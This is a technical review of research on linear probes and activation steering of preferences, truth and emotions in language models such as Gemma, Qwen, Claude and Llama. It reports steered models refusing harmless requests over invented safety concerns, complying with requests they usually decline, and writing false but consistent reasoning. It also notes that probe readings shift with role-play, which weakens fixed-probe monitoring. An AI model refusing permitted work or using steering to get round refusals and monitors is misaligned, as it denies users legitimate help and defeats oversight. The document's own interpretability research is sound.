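Of the possible interpretations of the probe, these experiments do least to test whether it tracks what is likely to appear in the answer. The commenter who suspected this was told that the probe scores each task on its own, when the model isn't choosing between tasks. But whatever changes a character's preferences also changes what a good predictor would expect it to write. For example, a persona that loves cheese is more likely to take up a cheese task with enthusiasm and at length, and a liar is more likely to say false things.

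The flip on harm fits this interpretation rather well. The researchers wrote the answers themselves, so when they read the vector, Gemma had just processed a harmful answer in its own turn. Such an answer is very unlikely from the Assistant but expected from Damien Kross, so the vector might be recording how surprising the answer was for the character. Computing the probability that Gemma assigns to each prepared answer under each persona would show whether surprise accounts for the scores.

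The two readings predict different scores when a character does what it dislikes. For example, a prompt could describe a tutor who finds maths tedious but always answers maths questions. An equation should then score high on a vector for how likely he is to do a task, but low on a vector for preference. Measuring his preference would need some care, because a forced choice between two tasks might reveal only what he would do.

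### Directions for truth move too

Other directions also change with the role a model is playing, which affects how much weight the flips deserve. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied directions for whether a statement is factual, mainly in the same Gemma-3-27B. They asked yes-or-no questions, supplied both possible answers in turn, and trained a logistic regression to tell from the residual stream over "Yes" or "No" whether the answer was correct. If $\phi(q, a)$ is the classifier's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, their main measure is

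$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\, \phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-}) \,\right],$$

where $a_i^{+}$ is the correct answer and $a_i^{-}$ the wrong one. A negative margin means that the direction rates wrong answers as more factual, so the measure works like the harmful-minus-harmless score.

A prompt announcing "opposite day", followed by two questions with reversed answers, turned the margin negative on basic science. A direction for ethics also flipped. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that these directions tracked which answer the model treated as the right behaviour, which matches the facts in ordinary use. So they retrained the factuality direction with opposite-day prompts included, to make it separate facts from instructions to reverse them.

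Readings along the new direction still changed over longer conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in another it teaches the user about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. By the end, the margin was negative for questions about the conversation's topic and roughly unchanged for general science. The model's answers changed similarly, with accuracy falling from 78% to zero on the chakra questions but staying at 95% on general facts. The cheese prompts were also selective, changing the scores most on tasks about cheese.

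The margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side of an argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious. It changed much less after Gemma processed two science-fiction stories as if it had written them at a user's request, one about a civilisation inside the sun and one about a language model that becomes conscious. A story about a conscious language model uses similar words to a conversation with one, so the difference suggests that the role matters more than the vocabulary. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the changes as role-play rather than changes of belief. They tested only a few conversations, and acknowledge that asking a question might itself shift the model's role.

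The theory predicts that a preference probe's reading will change with the role the model plays, whereas a factuality probe that does this has failed, because facts don't depend on who is speaking. But if directions for truth and ethics also flip when the character changes, a flip doesn't distinguish evaluation from other things a direction might represent. Any direction that an assistant's training ties to good answers might behave this way. The preference vector separates true from false statements and reverses when the model plays a liar, so it could overlap with the direction that flipped on opposite day, and both might track something like what the current character would endorse.

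The changes were clear in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion version, so larger models may be harder to monitor with a fixed probe. The changes can also affect steering. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction, read just before the answer, that biased Gemma towards "yes" when they added it in an empty context. Adding it had much the same effect after the conversation about consciousness, but pushed the answers towards "no" after the one about chakras.

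## Steering choices by adding a direction

Even a direction that tracks every change in a model's preferences might not influence its choices, so researchers also add the direction to the model's activations and check whether it picks different options. On Gemma-3-27B, this gave Gilg and colleagues nearly complete control over which task the model chose. Other researchers have changed models' choices with directions derived from stories about emotions and from judgments about values. But the size of the effect depends heavily on details such as the layer, and the method had almost no effect on Qwen-3.5-122B.

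### How contrastive steering works

Suppose a prompt offers a poem as Task A and an equation as Task B. Adding a preference direction to every token would raise the score of both tasks, and the choice might stay the same. Contrastive steering adds the direction over one task's tokens and subtracts it over the other's:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + cN u \ \text{ for tokens in Task A}, \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i - cN u \ \text{ for tokens in Task B}.$$

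Here $u$ is the direction, $N$ is the average length of the residual stream's vectors at that layer, and $c$ is the strength. Vectors are longer at some layers than at others, so giving the strength as a fraction of their length makes experiments easier to compare. At a strength of 0.06, the added vector is 6% as long as the average vector at that layer. A negative $c$ shifts the choice towards Task B.

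A push of 6% of a state's length, at right angles to the state, turns it by only about 3.4 degrees, but the push is large compared with how far a state usually extends along any one direction. If the state's length were spread evenly over Gemma's 5,376 dimensions, it would typically extend about 1.4% of that length along each, so the push is more than four times the usual amount. Steering can therefore put a model into states that it rarely or never reaches by itself, and its choices might change only because the push has damaged its processing.

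Gilg and colleagues had a second language model judge whether Gemma's steered answers were coherent. They also tracked refusals, because they computed the chance of picking the steered task only from trials in which Gemma picked one. If steering had made Gemma refuse 90% of the time, the result would have covered only the other 10% of trials. Refusals stayed near their usual rate, and the random-direction control described earlier rules out the size of the added vector as the explanation for the steering effect.

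### Choices between tasks in Gemma

Gilg and colleagues chose layer 23 after testing different layers on 50 pairs of tasks. They then measured the effect of steering on 150 pairs, balanced between harmful and harmless tasks. They trained the probe on activations at the token that closes the user's turn, but applied its direction to the tokens of the tasks. As the steering strength went from −0.06 to +0.06, the probability that Gemma chose the steered task rose from about 0.01 to about 0.99. The effect was about as large when one task was harmful and the other harmless, so steering could overcome one of Gemma's strongest preferences.

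The first 50 pairs tested strengths up to 0.05. The researchers adopted 0.06 as the endpoint after inspecting the results on the 150 pairs, so they describe the range as exploratory. Two pairs appeared in both sets, and 38 of the 150 contained at least one task from the first set. The late choice of endpoint probably makes little difference to the conclusion, because another comparison in the paper, apparently at a strength of 0.05, gives Gemma a swing of 0.94. Incoherent answers don't seem to explain the swing, since about 90% of answers still passed the judge's test at a strength of 0.10.

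Steering only one of the two tasks had a weaker effect, with a swing of about 0.50. If the effects of steering each task simply added up, the swing should have been larger. If contrastive steering raises the odds in an evenly matched pair to 99 to 1, steering one task should produce half the change in logits, giving odds of about 10 to 1. The model would then choose the steered task 9% of the time at one end of the range and 91% at the other, a swing of 0.82.

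The shortfall came partly from pairs in which both tasks were harmless. Subtracting the direction from one of these tasks made Gemma pick the other almost every time, but adding it gave only a small boost. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Gemma already values most ordinary tasks highly, so adding the direction can't raise their value much. If so, contrastive steering on harmless pairs works mainly by lowering the value of one task. Their results under the evil persona support this explanation. That persona avoids constructive tasks, so their value can rise further, and adding the direction to one harmless task raised its chance of being picked to above 70%.

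The effect of steering depended heavily on the layer. Gilg and colleagues tested 20 layers at a strength of 0.05, each with the probe trained at that layer. The effect was concentrated between layers 17 and 26, peaked at layer 23, and collapsed above layer 35. Yet probes read preferences best at layer 32 and could still read them well near the end of the network, so the layer with the most accurate probe isn't necessarily the best place to steer. One plausible reason is that later tokens collect information about the tasks in the middle layers, so steering the task tokens after that point is too late to affect the choice.

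### Why an earlier attempt moved choices by only 17 points

An earlier round of the same project had also steered Gemma contrastively, but found a much weaker effect. At its best strength, it moved the probability of choosing Task A by about 17 percentage points. A random direction moved it by −0.8 points on average, so the effect was real but modest. The two experiments differed in several ways:

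| | Earlier round | Later experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the direction | layer 31, at the start of the model's turn | layer 23, at the end of the user's turn |
| Pairs | 300 without a clear favourite | 150 balanced for harm |
| Strength with the reported effect | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Effect | about 17 points | from about 0.01 to 0.99 |

The choice of pairs is unlikely to explain the larger effect. The later set included pairs of harmful and harmless tasks, where Gemma usually has a clear favourite, so steering should have more difficulty changing its choices. But some of the earlier pairs may also have been hard to steer. The earlier selection averaged over both orders, so a pair in which Gemma always picks the task listed first would count as having no favourite, even though each single choice is nearly certain.

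Strength alone doesn't explain the difference either, because the earlier effect peaked at 0.03 and answers lost coherence beyond 0.05, according to the judge. The most likely cause is the layer. Layer 31 was the best place to read preferences in that round, but it lies outside the range where steering was most effective in the later sweep. Someone who had run only the first experiment could reasonably have concluded that the direction had little to do with choice. A weak steering result is therefore weak evidence against a direction's role in choice unless researchers have also tried other layers.

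### Steering other personas

Gilg and colleagues repeated the experiment with six persona prompts, still using the direction trained on the Assistant. On average, the probability of choosing the steered task rose from about 0.05 to 0.95. The swing ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 across the personas. Steering only one task gave a swing roughly half as large.

The evil persona picked whichever task received the positive push, which also counts against the idea that the direction just increases obedience to the persona prompt. The researchers also separated the evil persona's prompt from the tasks by moving it to an earlier turn, followed by a short acknowledgement from the assistant. The probability of choosing the steered task then ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, compared with 0.06 to 0.94 when everything was in one message.

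These swings are far more uniform across personas than the probe's readings, which predicted the evil persona's preferences only weakly. But the swings may not be better evidence that the personas share a representation of value, because they would look the same if the direction meant something like "this is the task to do". Adding such a signal to a task should make any persona do it, whatever that persona prefers. Choices between two tasks can't easily distinguish this signal from one for "this task is good", because the model should choose the steered task in either case.

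### Effects on open-ended answers

Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma on prompts that didn't offer a choice between options, such as "tell me about yourself" or a single request. With negative steering, the model refused harmless requests and cited made-up safety concerns. With positive steering, its responses claimed preferences of its own and rejected work as beneath it. When they asked it to rate its willingness from 1 to 10, its ratings ranged from 0 with the most negative steering to 12 with the most positive.

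The answers look more like a change in the model's attitude, from fearful to haughty, than a response to a "do this task" signal. Such a signal would not explain why positive steering sometimes leads to refusal. The evidence from these answers is weaker than the results on choices because it consists mostly of selected examples. In the earlier round, a small test with open-ended questions such as "how do you feel?" showed no strong effect.

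The effect also depended on the persona. When the evil persona answered questions about itself and its views, positive steering raised a judge's rating of how evil the answers were from 3.14 to 4.9. The Assistant's rating stayed near 1, the bottom of the scale, at every steering strength. The direction therefore seems to strengthen whatever character the model is playing, rather than add evil to every persona. However, it also changes the Assistant's stance in ways that don't obviously make it more like an assistant. Positive steering can also make Gemma comply with some requests that it normally declines.

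In another experiment, the researchers steered only one passage of a long prompt. They wrote business requests that contained a hidden ethical problem, such as an email tipping off a friend about an unannounced acquisition, and harmless versions that replaced the problem with a routine detail. Without steering, Gemma never raised ethical concerns about the harmless versions. It did so 49% of the time with negative steering on the routine detail, but only 2% of the time with steering on a neutral passage of similar length. The effect therefore depends on what the steered text is about, as one would expect if the direction changes how the model evaluates that text. A general shift in mood should have worked almost anywhere in the prompt. The test used only nine scenarios.

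### Emotion vectors that were never trained on choices

A probe trained to predict utilities will pick up anything correlated with them, so it would be more striking if adding a direction derived from something unrelated to choices also changed preferences. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

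The researchers started with 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion, the model wrote short stories about a character experiencing it, 12 on each of 100 topics. The researchers averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onwards, because the emotion should be apparent by then, and then averaged over all the stories for that emotion. They subtracted the average across emotions to remove what the stories had in common, which left a vector for each emotion. Finally, they ran emotionally neutral texts through the model, found the directions that accounted for half of the variation in the residual stream, and removed those directions from the emotion vectors.

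To measure preferences, they wrote 64 activities in eight categories and asked the model which of two it would prefer. They presented every pair in both orders, which makes $64 \times 63 = 4{,}032$ comparisons. They compared the logits for "A" and "B" and converted the results to Elo ratings. Openly admitting uncertainty scored highest, at 2885. Formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. These are stated preferences, because the model never carried out the activities.

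The researchers then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured the emotion vectors over the words describing the activity. The readings for "blissful" correlated with the Elo ratings at 0.71, and those for "hostile" at −0.74. The researchers had not used the ratings to build the vectors.

The researchers divided the activities into two groups of 32. They added an emotion vector to the tokens of the activities in one group, left the other group unsteered, and measured all the preferences again. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities' ratings by an average of 212 points, while steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across the 35 emotions tested, those whose readings correlated more strongly with preference also tended to have larger steering effects in the same direction (r = 0.85).

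In the Elo formula, a lead of 212 points means odds of $10^{212/400} \approx 3.4$ to 1. If two activities start with equal ratings and one gains 212 points, it should win about 77% of the time. If it drops 303 points instead, it should win about 15%. These percentages assume that the other activity's rating stays the same. But the 64 baseline ratings average exactly 1500, as they would if each comparison only moved points from loser to winner. If the steered ratings kept that average, a gain of 212 points for the steered half would imply an equal loss for the unsteered half. The average gap between the halves would then have grown by 424 points, enough to turn an even match into a 92% chance of winning.

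The strength of the push makes these numbers harder to interpret. Sofroniew and colleagues used a strength of 0.5 across several middle layers, about eight times the largest strength that Gilg and colleagues report for Gemma. Without steering, readings for "blissful" ranged from −0.019 to 0.038 across the 64 activities. If these readings are fractions of the state's length, as similar measurements in the study are, the push was almost nine times as large as that whole range.

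Steering this strong may change how the model interprets an activity, as well as how favorably it evaluates it. When Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to describe activities while steering it with "blissful" at a strength of 0.3, it still mentioned defrauding elderly people but called it "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength they used to measure preferences, the model described brightening someone's day and didn't mention fraud. They acknowledge that strong steering may confuse the model or degrade its perception of the input. Some of the 212-point rise could therefore come from the model interpreting unpleasant activities as vague, pleasant ones. They also measured preferences at other strengths, and the results around 0.3 probably better isolate the change in evaluation.

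The correlation of 0.85 across emotions also provides less evidence than 35 separate tests would. A language model's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is correlated at 0.76 with how strongly that emotion's readings tracked preference. This suggests the vectors share a component that runs from bad to good. If only that component affected choices, an emotion with more of it would have both a higher correlation between its readings and preference and a larger steering effect, so the 35 points would fall close to a line. The experiment would then have tested one direction many times, at different strengths. The result is still good evidence that this shared component can change stated preferences, and fits the idea of an evaluative representation rather well.

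As on Gemma, the choice of layer mattered more for steering than for predicting preferences. The "blissful" and "hostile" directions predicted preferences about equally well across layers, but steering with them had a strong effect only in the middle layers. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that attention heads in those layers might attend to the emotion represented on each activity's tokens and select the activity with the more pleasant emotion.

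### A reproduction with the opposite sign

The result has not yet been replicated convincingly in a smaller model. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* (Hong, 2026), a post on a personal website, repeated the procedure on Llama 3.1 8B with the same 171 emotions and the same number of stories. The readings again correlated with preferences, as measured by Elo ratings. The correlation was −0.71 for "hostile" and 0.70 for "content", which replaced "blissful".

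Steering had tiny and mostly reversed effects, with only 3 of 35 emotions moving preferences in the expected direction. Steering with "content" lowered the ratings of steered activities by 4.6 points, while steering with "hostile" raised them by 0.7. A loss of 4.6 points reduces an activity's chance of winning an even match from 50% to 49.3%.

Hong still considers the result strong evidence of causal structure, because the steering effects correlated at −0.96 with the emotions' original correlations. That shows the effects were systematic, but a pleasant emotion that makes activities slightly less attractive is hard to reconcile with the original finding. He suggests that pleasant emotions made Llama suppress unsafe activities so strongly that the average fell. He also notes that Llama's ratings cover a range 3.6 times narrower than Claude's. This difference would reduce a gain of 212 points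 to about 59, which is still far from −4.6.

The choice of layer may again explain the reversal. Hong steered at a single layer two-thirds of the way through the network, whereas the original experiment steered at several middle layers and found little effect elsewhere. A smaller trial on the same model, with 30 emotions and far fewer stories, had produced the expected sign for all 10 emotions checked. The reversal is therefore too unstable to count as a refutation, and the experiment is worth repeating in Llama's middle layers.

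### One axis for agreement, value and truth

Lu and colleagues' Valence-Assent Axis is the first principal component of a model's activations on statements about values. They derived it from 134 of the 175 statements. They asked their main model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, whether it supported or opposed each statement, and separately asked it to rate its support from 0 to 9. They computed the component at the last token of the prompt in each format. The two components were most similar at layer 28 of 48, so they steered at that layer.

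The researchers added the direction at every token because they wanted to change a single judgment rather than favour one of two options. They used the widest range of steering strengths over which the model's average support for the statements about values rose steadily. This choice guarantees a smooth effect on those statements, so other tasks provide better evidence. When the model classified news headlines as positive or negative, steering shifted its answers as expected. This task used the answer letters M and N instead of A and B, so a bias towards the letter for "support" can't explain the effect.

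In another task, the model chose between two words after a meaningless string of characters. Steering had a strong effect when one word was positive and the other negative, such as "correct" and "incorrect", but no effect distinguishable from chance on neutral pairs such as "apple" and "banana". Neutral pairs are a stricter control than a random direction because they test the same steering on the same kind of choice. The result shows that the axis doesn't favour one position or make the model answer more decisively in general.

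The axis also tracked judgments about facts. Lu and colleagues derived a separate axis from true and false statements about the order of letters in the alphabet, and the statements' readings on the two axes correlated at 0.995. They conclude that the model represents "good" and "true" on a shared dimension. But both sets of readings come from the last token, where the model is about to agree or disagree, so both axes might represent agreement. Their results on smaller models fit this explanation, because the axis followed those models' answers more closely than the truth. Steering along an agreement axis could change many choices even if the axis doesn't represent how much the model favours an option.

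Steering also changed the reasons the model gave. Lu and colleagues asked it to write out its reasoning before its answer while they steered it. When they steered it towards accepting that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary, it wrote that "i" comes before "h" and then gave the wrong answer. On a question about toads and frogs, it stressed their differences when steered towards "no" and cited their shared biological group when steered towards "yes". Steering against the correct answer made false but internally consistent arguments much more common.

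They also asked the model to evaluate debatable claims, such as that aliens have visited Earth. Steering shifted the model's conclusions more than its arguments. At the strongest negative push, 66.7% of the arguments counted as sound, compared with 36.7% at the strongest positive push. This difference is unsurprising because the claims included conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, which are easier to argue against soundly than to defend.

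Lu and colleagues call this the subordination of reasoning, meaning that the model's stance directs how it builds its arguments. The experiment shows that a push along the axis can distort the written reasoning, and they found the same effect in all eight models they tested. It doesn't show that the model normally takes a stance before it reasons. The push was present throughout, while the model read the question and wrote its reasoning, so it could have changed each step directly. In some cases, the reasoning stayed factually correct but the answer contradicted it, which suggests that the push can also change the answer directly rather than through the reasoning.

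### Preferences for its own work, and for risk

Steering can also change how much a language model favours its own writing. Developers often use language models to compare models' answers, and these judges tend to favour their own. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, studied this in Llama-3.1-8B. They had Llama and GPT-3.5 each summarise 1,000 news articles, then asked Llama to choose the better summary of each article. They counted a vote for Llama's own summary as justified only if most of three models from other families also preferred it.

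The researchers computed one kind of steering vector as the difference in means between examples with and without the bias. They found another by gradient descent, adjusting the vector until it made Llama choose GPT-3.5's summary on biased examples. Only some versions told Llama which summary was its own. The table shows the share of votes that each method reversed. An ideal method would reverse all the votes in the first column and none in the others.

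| Method | Unjustified votes for its own summary | Justified votes for its own summary | Justified votes for the other summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, authorship shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Difference in means, authorship hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Gradient descent, authorship shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Gradient descent, authorship hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

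Three of the four vectors reversed 97% of the biased votes, which the abstract presents as the main success. But the difference-in-means vector also reversed most of the votes in which Llama had been right to choose its own summary, so it seems to push the model towards the other summary regardless of quality. The vector from gradient descent with authorship hidden reversed about half of all the sound votes. Fine-tuning corrected fewer biased votes but reversed far fewer sound ones. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that self-preference may involve several directions or a nonlinear representation. A large change in the target behaviour doesn't show that a vector is specific to it, so one also needs to check choices that should have stayed the same.

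Researchers have also applied steering to risk preferences, which are more familiar from economics. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) compares three ways to derive a vector for risk in Gemma-2-9B. The first uses 3,000 linked choices by the model. The second uses certainty equivalents, which are the sure amounts that someone values as much as a gamble. For example, a person who values an even chance of $100 or nothing as much as a sure $40 is averse to risk, because the gamble is worth $50 on average. The third subtracts the model's activations on words about safety from its activations on words about risk, without using its choices.

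This comparison is useful because a direction that represents the concept of risk may not represent a liking for it. Vectors derived from choices are closer to a preference, but they could still reflect the size of the prizes or some other property of the gambles. The study tested all three on four gambles used to study how people's attitudes to risk vary. People tend to take risks when gains are unlikely or losses are likely, and to avoid them when gains are likely or losses are unlikely. With so few gambles, a change in choices could depend on the particular sums and probabilities, so testing a vector on many new gambles would better show whether it changes a general attitude to risk.

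### Moving a choice without being its usual cause

The Gemma experiment gives strong evidence that adding the preference vector can change which task the model picks. This doesn't show that the model ordinarily chooses by comparing tasks along that direction, even when the direction also predicts choices well.

Suppose a model chooses between tasks by computing $2p + q$ for each, where $p$ and $q$ are the projections of the task's state on two directions. A liked task has $p = 1$ and $q = 0.1$, and a disliked one has $p = -1$ and $q = -0.1$. The logit gap between them is

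$$2 \times (1 - (-1)) + (0.1 - (-0.1)) = 4.2,$$

so the model picks the liked task 98.5% of the time. A probe that reads $q$ would separate liked from disliked tasks perfectly. Subtracting 5 from the liked task's $q$ and adding 5 to the other's would change the gap to −5.8, and the model would almost always pick the task it dislikes. By both tests, $q$ looks like the source of the preference. Yet in ordinary use nearly all of the gap comes from $p$, and without $q$ the model would still pick the liked task 98.2% of the time.

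Steering is especially prone to this problem when the push is much larger than the natural differences between options, as it probably was in the emotion study. Small pushes, matched to the range of ordinary readings, would give a better idea of how much a direction normally contributes. A more direct test is to remove the direction. When Gilg and colleagues did this on Gemma, the model's choices barely changed.

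## When a readable direction does not steer

Adding the preference vector hardly changed Qwen-3.5-122B's choices, although a probe predicted its preferences better than Gemma's. Gilg and colleagues report that the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.946 on Qwen and 0.874 on Gemma, each at the layer they steered. But the swing in choices from steering was only about 0.06 on Qwen, compared with 0.94 on Gemma.

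### What the Qwen pilot rules out

The experiment on Qwen was a pilot with 10 pairs of tasks. Gilg and colleagues used the same contrastive procedure as on Gemma and tested six layers at a strength of 0.05.

| Layer | Depth in the network | Swing |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25% | −0.05 |
| 24 | 50% | +0.02 |
| 28 | 58% | +0.03 |
| 33 | 69% | +0.01 |
| 38 | 79% | +0.06 |
| 43 | 90% | 0.00 |

With ten pairs, a single pair switching completely from one task to the other would add 0.10 to the swing, so none of these figures is clearly different from zero. Ten pairs are still enough to rule out a swing similar to Gemma's at these layers and this strength.

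They also tried strengths of 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 at layer 38. The swing stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 and did not grow steadily with strength. At a strength of 2.0, the added vector is twice as long as the average state, so the states at each task's tokens must contain little besides the direction. On Gemma, a strength of only 0.10 made some answers incoherent. The simplest explanation is that by layer 38, Qwen makes little use of the task tokens when it chooses.

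The Qwen scan may have missed the layers where steering works. On Gemma, steering worked best at layers 17 to 26, or 27% to 42% of the way through the network, but the Qwen scan tested no layers between 25% and 50%. The same six depths on Gemma would have been roughly layers 16, 31, 36, 43, 49 and 56. The best of these is probably layer 31, where steering moved choices by only about 17 points in the earlier round, so the same scan on Gemma would have found a weak effect at best. If Qwen has a similar range, it lies at about layers 13 to 20, which nobody has tested.

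Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen's architecture may be responsible. In a dense model such as Gemma, all tokens in a layer go through the same feed-forward block. In a mixture-of-experts model such as Qwen-3.5-122B, each layer has many smaller blocks, called experts, and a small network called a router sends each token to only a few of them. Steering might change which experts a token goes to, or reach experts that respond to it differently. Gilg and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding one direction had weaker effects on large mixture-of-experts models, and methods that took the routing into account worked better. In research on written reasoning, the answers of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, another mixture-of-experts model, were also hard to steer. But Gilg and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from one model and a small pilot.

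### A mixture-of-experts model that does steer

Other work on the same model family counts against the broadest version of this explanation. Yap steered a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. In each layer, its router picks 8 of 256 experts, and one additional expert processes every token. The model worked through 50 scenarios in which it could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user for help. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user.

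Adding a vector for autonomy at twice its original length reduced these questions from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. The rise was 1.01 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 1.43. At five times the vector's length, the model stopped calling tools. The usable range was narrow, but within it a single direction changed what a mixture-of-experts model did, so routing doesn't prevent steering in general.

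The comparison with the larger Qwen is only partly fair. Yap pushed every token in the same direction to make the model more likely to act, whereas Gilg and colleagues pushed two tasks in opposite directions within one prompt. It may be easier to make a model more active than to make it favour one option. Yap's three successful vectors also acted at 38% to 55% of the network's depth, earlier than the layer where Gilg and colleagues tried strong pushes.

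Yap's pushes were also larger than those in the six-layer scan. One successful push was 12.8 times the residual stream's root-mean-square norm. Even if this norm means the typical size of a single entry in the vector rather than the vector's whole length, the push was about 28% of that length ($12.8/\sqrt{2048}$), nearly six times the 5% used in the scan.

Yap did not test random directions, so some of the effect could come from disturbing the model. But the vectors had different effects. Under the autonomy vector, 48% of tool calls ran code, while under a vector for eagerness to use tools, 88% were web searches. Steering for autonomy only while the model was writing changed nothing, but steering only the prompt produced about 60% of the full effect. Gilg and colleagues also steered the prompt, so where they steered can't explain why steering failed on Qwen.

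One of Yap's own failures is harder to attribute to the architecture. The vectors for eagerness to use tools and willingness to take risks came from the same autoencoder and had similar lengths. Their probes explained 79.2% and 79.5% of the variance in their labels, respectively. At three times its length, the tool-use vector raised tool calls other than questions from 0.30 to 4.00 per scenario. The risk vector mostly suppressed the model's activity and did not reliably increase such calls at any strength. Neither routing nor depth explains this difference well, since the model and layer were the same.

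Yap concludes that the risk direction accompanies the behaviour without causing it. A more ordinary explanation is that the labels used to train the probe described the prompts rather than behaviour, so the probe could score well by detecting the prompts' wording. Gilg and colleagues trained their probe on actual choices, which makes this mistake less likely.

### The best probe is seldom the best push

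Comparing Qwen with Gemma can't show what went wrong because the models differ in too many ways. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) kept the model and layer fixed and varied only the direction. They looked for directions in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B that represent whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive.

They started from the difference in means, $v$, and the covariance $\Sigma$ of the activations within each class, and computed

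$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} v .$$

When $\lambda$ is very large, this gives the difference in means. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the direction corrects more for other features that vary within each class, as the logistic classifier did for task length in the two-dimensional example. They measured $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average variance per dimension.

A stronger push usually has a larger effect, so the comparison needs a common scale. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much each push changed the model's next-word predictions on 200 unrelated sentences, and compared directions using pushes that changed those predictions by the same amount.

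Probes did best near $\lambda = \tau$, where they scored a random example with the property above a random example without it 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the difference in means. Steering worked best between $\lambda = 10\tau$ and $316\tau$, where the direction was much closer to the difference in means. For truth, steering with the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ moved the model's answers only 21% to 64% as far as steering with the difference in means did.

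They repeated the comparison at ten depths. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the range of best steering directions lay further towards the difference in means than the range of best probes, and in 55 of these the two ranges didn't overlap. The 60 combinations are not independent, since they come from three models and neighbouring layers, but the consistency makes it unlikely that the result depends on one badly chosen layer.

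The results for sentiment depend more on the experimental details. At first, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means, and some directions between the two had 27% to 56% more effect. But the probe had read up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the review's first 24 words and the phrase "Overall, the experience was". When both used the short prompts, the direction at $\tau$ steered only 22% to 54% as strongly as the difference in means, and the directions in between lost their advantage in two of the three models.

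Gilg and colleagues also fitted the preference vector on different prompts from the ones they steered. Steering worked on Gemma despite this mismatch, but it might not work on Qwen.

Sadeghi and Becker also tested a geometric explanation, in which only the part of a push that lies along the difference in means changes the behaviour. Directions near the best probe had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference in means, and they could be pushed only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard before reaching the same side effect. For truth, this predicts that the direction at $\tau$ should have 38% of the effect of the difference in means on Llama and 33% on Qwen and Gemma. The measured figures were 21% on Llama, 25% on Qwen and 64% on Gemma. The explanation gets the general pattern right but predicts too small an effect on Gemma.

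The preference vector on Gemma is probably near the probing end of such a family. In ridge regression, the penalty divided by the number of examples plays roughly the role of $\lambda$. With a penalty of 4,642 and 4,000 training tasks, this is about 1.16. Standardised activations have an average variance of 1, so the value is close to $\tau$, where probes for truth and sentiment read best. The match is only approximate, because utilities are continuous and the regression uses the covariance of all tasks together. Still, the match suggests that a difference in means between liked and disliked tasks might steer better.

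However, a badly aligned direction is unlikely to explain the whole failure on Qwen. If the preference vector had a cosine of 0.3 with the direction that matters, a push about three times as strong should make up for the misalignment. Pushes 40 times as strong as those in the scan were tried at layer 38.

### Choosing between two instructions

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap between reading and steering. It tested what models do when the developer's instructions, placed in a system prompt, conflict with the user's. For example, the system prompt might ask for an answer in JSON, a structured data format, while the user asks for plain text. Developers usually expect a model to follow the system prompt, but across 41 kinds of conflict, Llama-3.1-8B did so in only about 10% of cases. Here too the model chooses between two options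 in its prompt, although authority rather than preference should decide the choice.

Before the model wrote anything, a linear probe on its activations predicted which side would win with 97% accuracy, after balancing the two outcomes. A classifier given only the type of conflict and the phrasing of the instructions reached 80%. Much of the probe's accuracy therefore came from how the model tends to settle particular conflicts, but the activations also contained other information about the outcome.

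Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested steering on four kinds of conflicting instructions, including past versus present tense and "Hello" versus "Greetings" as the first word. An automatic check recorded which instruction each answer followed, but it is misleading for broken text. In one setting, it counted 27.6% of answers as following the system prompt, although 98.3% of all answers were repetitive loops. The researchers therefore removed broken answers and measured what share of the rest followed the system prompt.

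| Direction added at layer 12 | Genuine answers that follow the system prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 0.132 |
| Strongest linear separation | 0.156 |
| Probe for one conflict, strength 5 | 0.11 to 0.26 |
| Average of the four probes, strength 5 | 0.395 |
| Average of the four probes, strength 7 | 0.530 |

When Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered with the direction that best separated the outcomes, it had almost no useful effect and caused refusals and repetition. They computed this direction by correcting the difference in means with the inverse covariance, using a correction term of only $10^{-6}$ to stabilise the calculation. This places it towards the extreme probing end of the family that Sadeghi and Becker studied, where they would also predict weak steering. But Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not steer with the plain difference in means, so their experiment can't show whether it would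 have worked better.

Averaging probably helped because the four probes shared a useful component, while the rest of each probe was specific to one conflict. Suppose that each probe has a cosine of 0.5 with the shared component, and that the remaining parts are at right angles to one another. The cosine between the average and the shared component is then

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.25 + 0.75/4}} \approx 0.76 .$$

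A similar approach could work for preferences. Researchers could fit a separate probe to the tasks in each topic and steer with the average of their directions, which should be less specific to topics such as mathematics or fiction.

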